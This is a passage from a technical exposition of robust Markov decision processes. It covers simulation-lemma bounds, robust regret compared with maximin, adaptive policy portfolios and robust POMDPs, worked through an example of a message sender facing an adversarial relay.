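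$$D\le\delta\cdot\text{span}+\gamma D,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad D\le\frac{\delta\cdot\text{span}}{1-\gamma}.$$

For a sender that always uses the capped relay, the span is 1, the difference between a delivered and a lost message. With $\delta=0.02$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound allows a loss of 0.2. This would reduce the guarantee from 0.732 to 0.532, well below the 0.685 from direct sending.

The exact loss is much smaller, at 0.024. The worst error moves 0.02 of probability from delivered to lost, which gives $(0.58,0.2,0.22)$ and a value of $0.58/0.82\approx0.707$. The relay is still the better choice at that value.

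The difference comes from the factor $1/(1-\gamma)=10$, which counts an error at every step of a process that never ends, whereas most messages finish on the first attempt. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the difference between two kernels' values as a discounted sum of one-step errors along the true trajectory. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) similarly weights the error in each state-action pair by how often the policy reaches that pair. In the relay example, the expected discounted number of attempts is $1/(1-0.9\cdot0.2)\approx1.22$, and $0.02\cdot1.22\approx0.024$.

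A checker who doesn't know the true kernel can bound the loss by using the largest possible number of attempts. The probability of a retry is at most $0.4+0.02$, which gives at most 1.61 discounted attempts and a loss of at most 0.032, so the relay is worth at least 0.700. For an exact answer, the checker can enlarge every credal set by $\delta$ and solve the attacker's MDP again.

The general bound is also loose when errors are large. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, consider two models with the same rewards, between 0 and 1 per step, and transitions that differ by at most $\delta$. The usual bound on the difference in value is $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.2$, this is 18, although no policy can earn more than 10 in total. They replace it with

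$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

which gives about 6.4. The usual proof charges for an error of $\delta$ at every step, as if a process that had already gone wrong could go wrong again. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the two state distributions still overlaps, which is at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$ steps.

The bound is tight because a pair of models attains it. In one, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1 per step. In the other, it moves with probability $\delta$ per step to a state with no reward. *Theoretical Foundations* concludes from this that improvements must come from the learning objective rather than a sharper analysis. This holds for bounds that must cover every model, but for a particular policy, as with the relay, counting visits can still make a large difference.

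The span must also include outcomes that the modeller left out. If an attacker can forge a receipt with probability 0.02, and the sender loses 5 by relying on it, the span is 6 and the relay's value drops by about 0.146, to 0.585.

### The price of pessimism

A policy with a correct worst-case guarantee can still earn much less than another policy would have. Without the cap on losses, the relay's worst-case value is 0.659, so the maximin policy sends directly and earns 0.685. If the attacker commits to one kernel and that kernel delivers every message, the relay would have earned 0.989, so the sender forgoes 0.304. A sender that always uses the relay forgoes at most 0.026, when the attacker loses every message it can.

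These figures are the two policies' robust regrets. The robust regret of a policy is its largest shortfall from the best policy for the true kernel:

$$\mathrm{Rreg}(\pi)=\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\Big[\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',P)-R(\pi,P)\Big].$$

In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) recommend minimising maximum regret, arguing that maximin policies are often too conservative and do poorly in most of the possible scenarios. Engelen and colleagues add that a low worst-case value may only mean that some transition kernel is hard for every policy.

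Regret is much harder to compute than a worst-case value, even if the attacker can choose separately for each state and action. Rigter and colleagues give a dynamic programming method for this case, which they describe as exact, and state that deterministic policies are sufficient. A small example contradicts the statement about policies. Suppose a sender has two routes, one that delivers with probability 0.5 and another that delivers with a fixed but unknown probability $p$ between 0 and 1. Always taking the same route can lead to a regret of 0.5, whichever route it is, but choosing by a fair coin toss limits the regret to at most 0.25.

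The method misses this because it assumes that an attacker who reacts to each action can cause no more regret than one who commits in advance. A reacting attacker would set $p=1$ when the sender takes the known route and $p=0$ when it takes the other, but a committed attacker must pick one value. The credal sets are separate, but the best policy for the true kernel depends on the whole kernel. The method's result is therefore an upper bound on the regret and can be twice the true minimum, as it is here.

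Engelen and colleagues prove that finding the smallest robust regret is NP-hard for state-action rectangular sets, and that checking a claimed regret for one given policy is coNP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist for either. Checking only the corners of the set can also miss the largest regret. In one of their examples, each attempt fails with an unknown probability $x$. Giving up after a failure, compared with trying again, has zero regret at $x=0$, where attempts never fail, and at $x=1$, where they never succeed, but its regret reaches a maximum of $7-4\sqrt3\approx0.072$ at $x\approx0.54$.

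### Policy portfolios

If the true kernel is fixed, the agent can prepare several policies in advance and find out after deployment which one works best. Engelen and colleagues call such a collection an adaptive policy portfolio. Its robust regret compares the best policy for each kernel with the best member of the portfolio for that kernel.

One example is an actuator, a device that moves part of a machine, with an unknown slip level $p$ between 0 and 1. It has nine possible calibrations $c$, spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and each attempt succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. The best single calibration, $c=1/2$, has a regret of $1/4$. The regret falls to $1/16$ with three calibrations, at 0, $1/2$ and 1, and to $1/64$ with five.

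For larger models, the method divides the range of the unknown parameters into 100 cells and computes the optimal policy for the midpoint of each cell. It then evaluates every policy on every cell, groups policies with similar results, and keeps one from each group. The tests covered three drone navigation problems with uncertain wind and actuator failures, and a data centre with uncertain cooling and ambient conditions. The table gives the largest regret found in random samples of the parameters, averaged over three runs.

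| Problem | 1 policy | 2 policies | 5 policies | 10 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 98 states | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Drone, 358 states | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Drone, 1,813 states | 0.126 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| Data centre, 330 states | 14.28 | 3.86 | 2.79 | 0.80 |

A second policy removes most of the regret in three of the four problems. But the maximum value is 100 for the drones and 2,080 for the data centre, so even a single policy lost less than 1% of the maximum in the sampled cases. Random samples can also miss the worst parameters. Certifying a portfolio's true regret is harder than certifying a single policy's, and even with state-action rectangular sets, it is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial inequality holds for all real values of its variables.

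The regrets in the table also apply only if the agent already knows which member to use. Engelen and colleagues use a bandit algorithm to find it. In tests with ten policies for the data centre, the algorithm had identified the best one after 10,000 trials in only about half of the runs, although the policy it recommended by then was almost as good.

### The case for maximin against an opponent

Engelen and colleagues recommend portfolios for environments that are fixed and that the agent can partly identify after deployment. An attacker's behavior may be neither fixed nor identifiable. The relay earns 0.989 only if the attacker delivers every message, which an attacker that wants to hurt the sender won't do. Against such an attacker, the sender gives up 0.026 on every message with no chance of gaining the 0.304. An attacker could also deliver messages while the sender tries out its portfolio,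 then start dropping them once the sender has settled on the relay.

The choice between the two criteria therefore depends on how likely the sender thinks the attacker is to be hostile. If a hostile attacker drops as much as it can and a non-hostile one delivers everything, the relay has the higher expected value unless the probability of hostility exceeds about 92%. A sender that can't estimate that probability, or can't accept a value below 0.685, has good reason to choose maximin.

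Some pessimism can be avoided without lowering the guarantee. Several policies can have the same worst-case value but perform very differently against milder attackers. Engelen and colleagues point to "best-effort" methods, which choose among these policies.

### Whether the agent sees the state

In the relay example, the sender always learns what happened to its message. If it instead knew only that no receipt had arrived, it couldn't tell whether the message was late or lost, so it couldn't follow a policy that treats the two cases differently. The guaranteed value computed for the fully observed model would then be only an upper bound on what the sender can guarantee.

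A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models this by giving the agent an observation in place of the state. If the agent knows the probabilities, it can summarise everything it has seen in a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states, and plan as if the belief were the state. In a robust POMDP, the agent doesn't know the attacker's choices, so it has a set of possible beliefs.

*Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Rasouli and Saghafian, 2018) shows that this set isn't enough to choose the best action. Suppose the attacker has secretly put the agent in state $x$ or state $y$, and that the agent has already earned 3 if it is in $x$ and nothing if it is in $y$. The agent must choose between an action that pays 0 in $x$ and 1 in $y$, and one that pays 2 in $x$ and 0 in $y$. If it considered only future rewards, it would take the first action with probability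 2/3, which guarantees an expected future reward of 2/3. But its total reward in $x$ is at least 3 whatever it does, so it should protect itself against $y$. Always taking the first action guarantees a total of 1, while randomising guarantees an expected total of only 2/3.

Rasouli and Saghafian therefore add a "reward-to-reach" to the agent's information. For each possible belief, this is the smallest expected reward the agent could have earned so far if the attacker had brought about that belief. An agent that sees the state doesn't need the reward-to-reach, because the rewards it has already earned are the same for every action it might take next.

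Commitment also matters more when states are hidden. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, prove that the optimal value of a robust POMDP can depend on whether the attacker commits or adapts, and on whether the agent or the attacker moves first. They illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty with a delivery drone, where a dented blade causes an unknown but constant drift and the wind keeps changing. They also found that existing algorithms rely on different, often unstated assumptions about this.

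Suppose a sender has to guess whether each of two messages took the north or the south line, and earns 1 for each correct guess. The first message passes through a hijacked relay, which picks north with a probability $p$ that the attacker sets. The second passes through either the same relay or an honest one that always picks south, with equal probability, and the sender can't tell which. An adaptive attacker uses $p=1/2$ for the first message and $p=1$ for the second, so the sender can't expect more than 1 in total. A committed attacker must use the same $p$ for both. The sender can then guess north with probability 3/4 for the first message and south for the second, and expect

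$$(0.25+0.5p)+(1-0.5p)=1.25$$

for every $p$. The attacker has only one credal set to choose from here, so rectangularity does not remove the difference.

Planning is also far harder. In *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) show that robust POMDPs with an adaptive attacker, whose credal sets are given as lists of corners, are equivalent to stochastic games in which players have limited information. They then use known results about these games to classify many planning problems. The table covers an agent that wants to reach a target.

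| What the agent wants to ensure | Both see the state | Only the attacker sees it | Neither fully sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| reaching the target in every possible run | linear time | exponential time | exponential time |
| reaching it with probability 1 | linear time | exponential time | open |
| reaching it with probability as close to 1 as desired | linear time | undecidable | undecidable |
| reaching it with at least a given probability | in NP and coNP | undecidable | undecidable |

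"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. With discounting, the agent can still approximate the guaranteed value by ignoring rewards far in the future. Looking 66 steps ahead is enough for an accuracy of 0.01 when $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards are at most 1 per step. But with two actions and two observations per step, there are more than $10^{39}$ possible histories of that length.

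Checking a given policy is much easier than finding one. If the policy has finite memory, the checker can again solve the attacker's MDP, with a state that combines the hidden state and the policy's memory. The result is exact for an adaptive attacker that sees everything and a lower bound for any weaker attacker. For the sender that guesses north with probability 3/4 and then south, this gives 0.25 for the first message and 0.5 for the second. A supplier's promise of 1.25 for this policy would hold against a committed attacker, but an adaptive one could limit the sender to 0.75, less than the total of 1 the sender could secure with two coin tosses.
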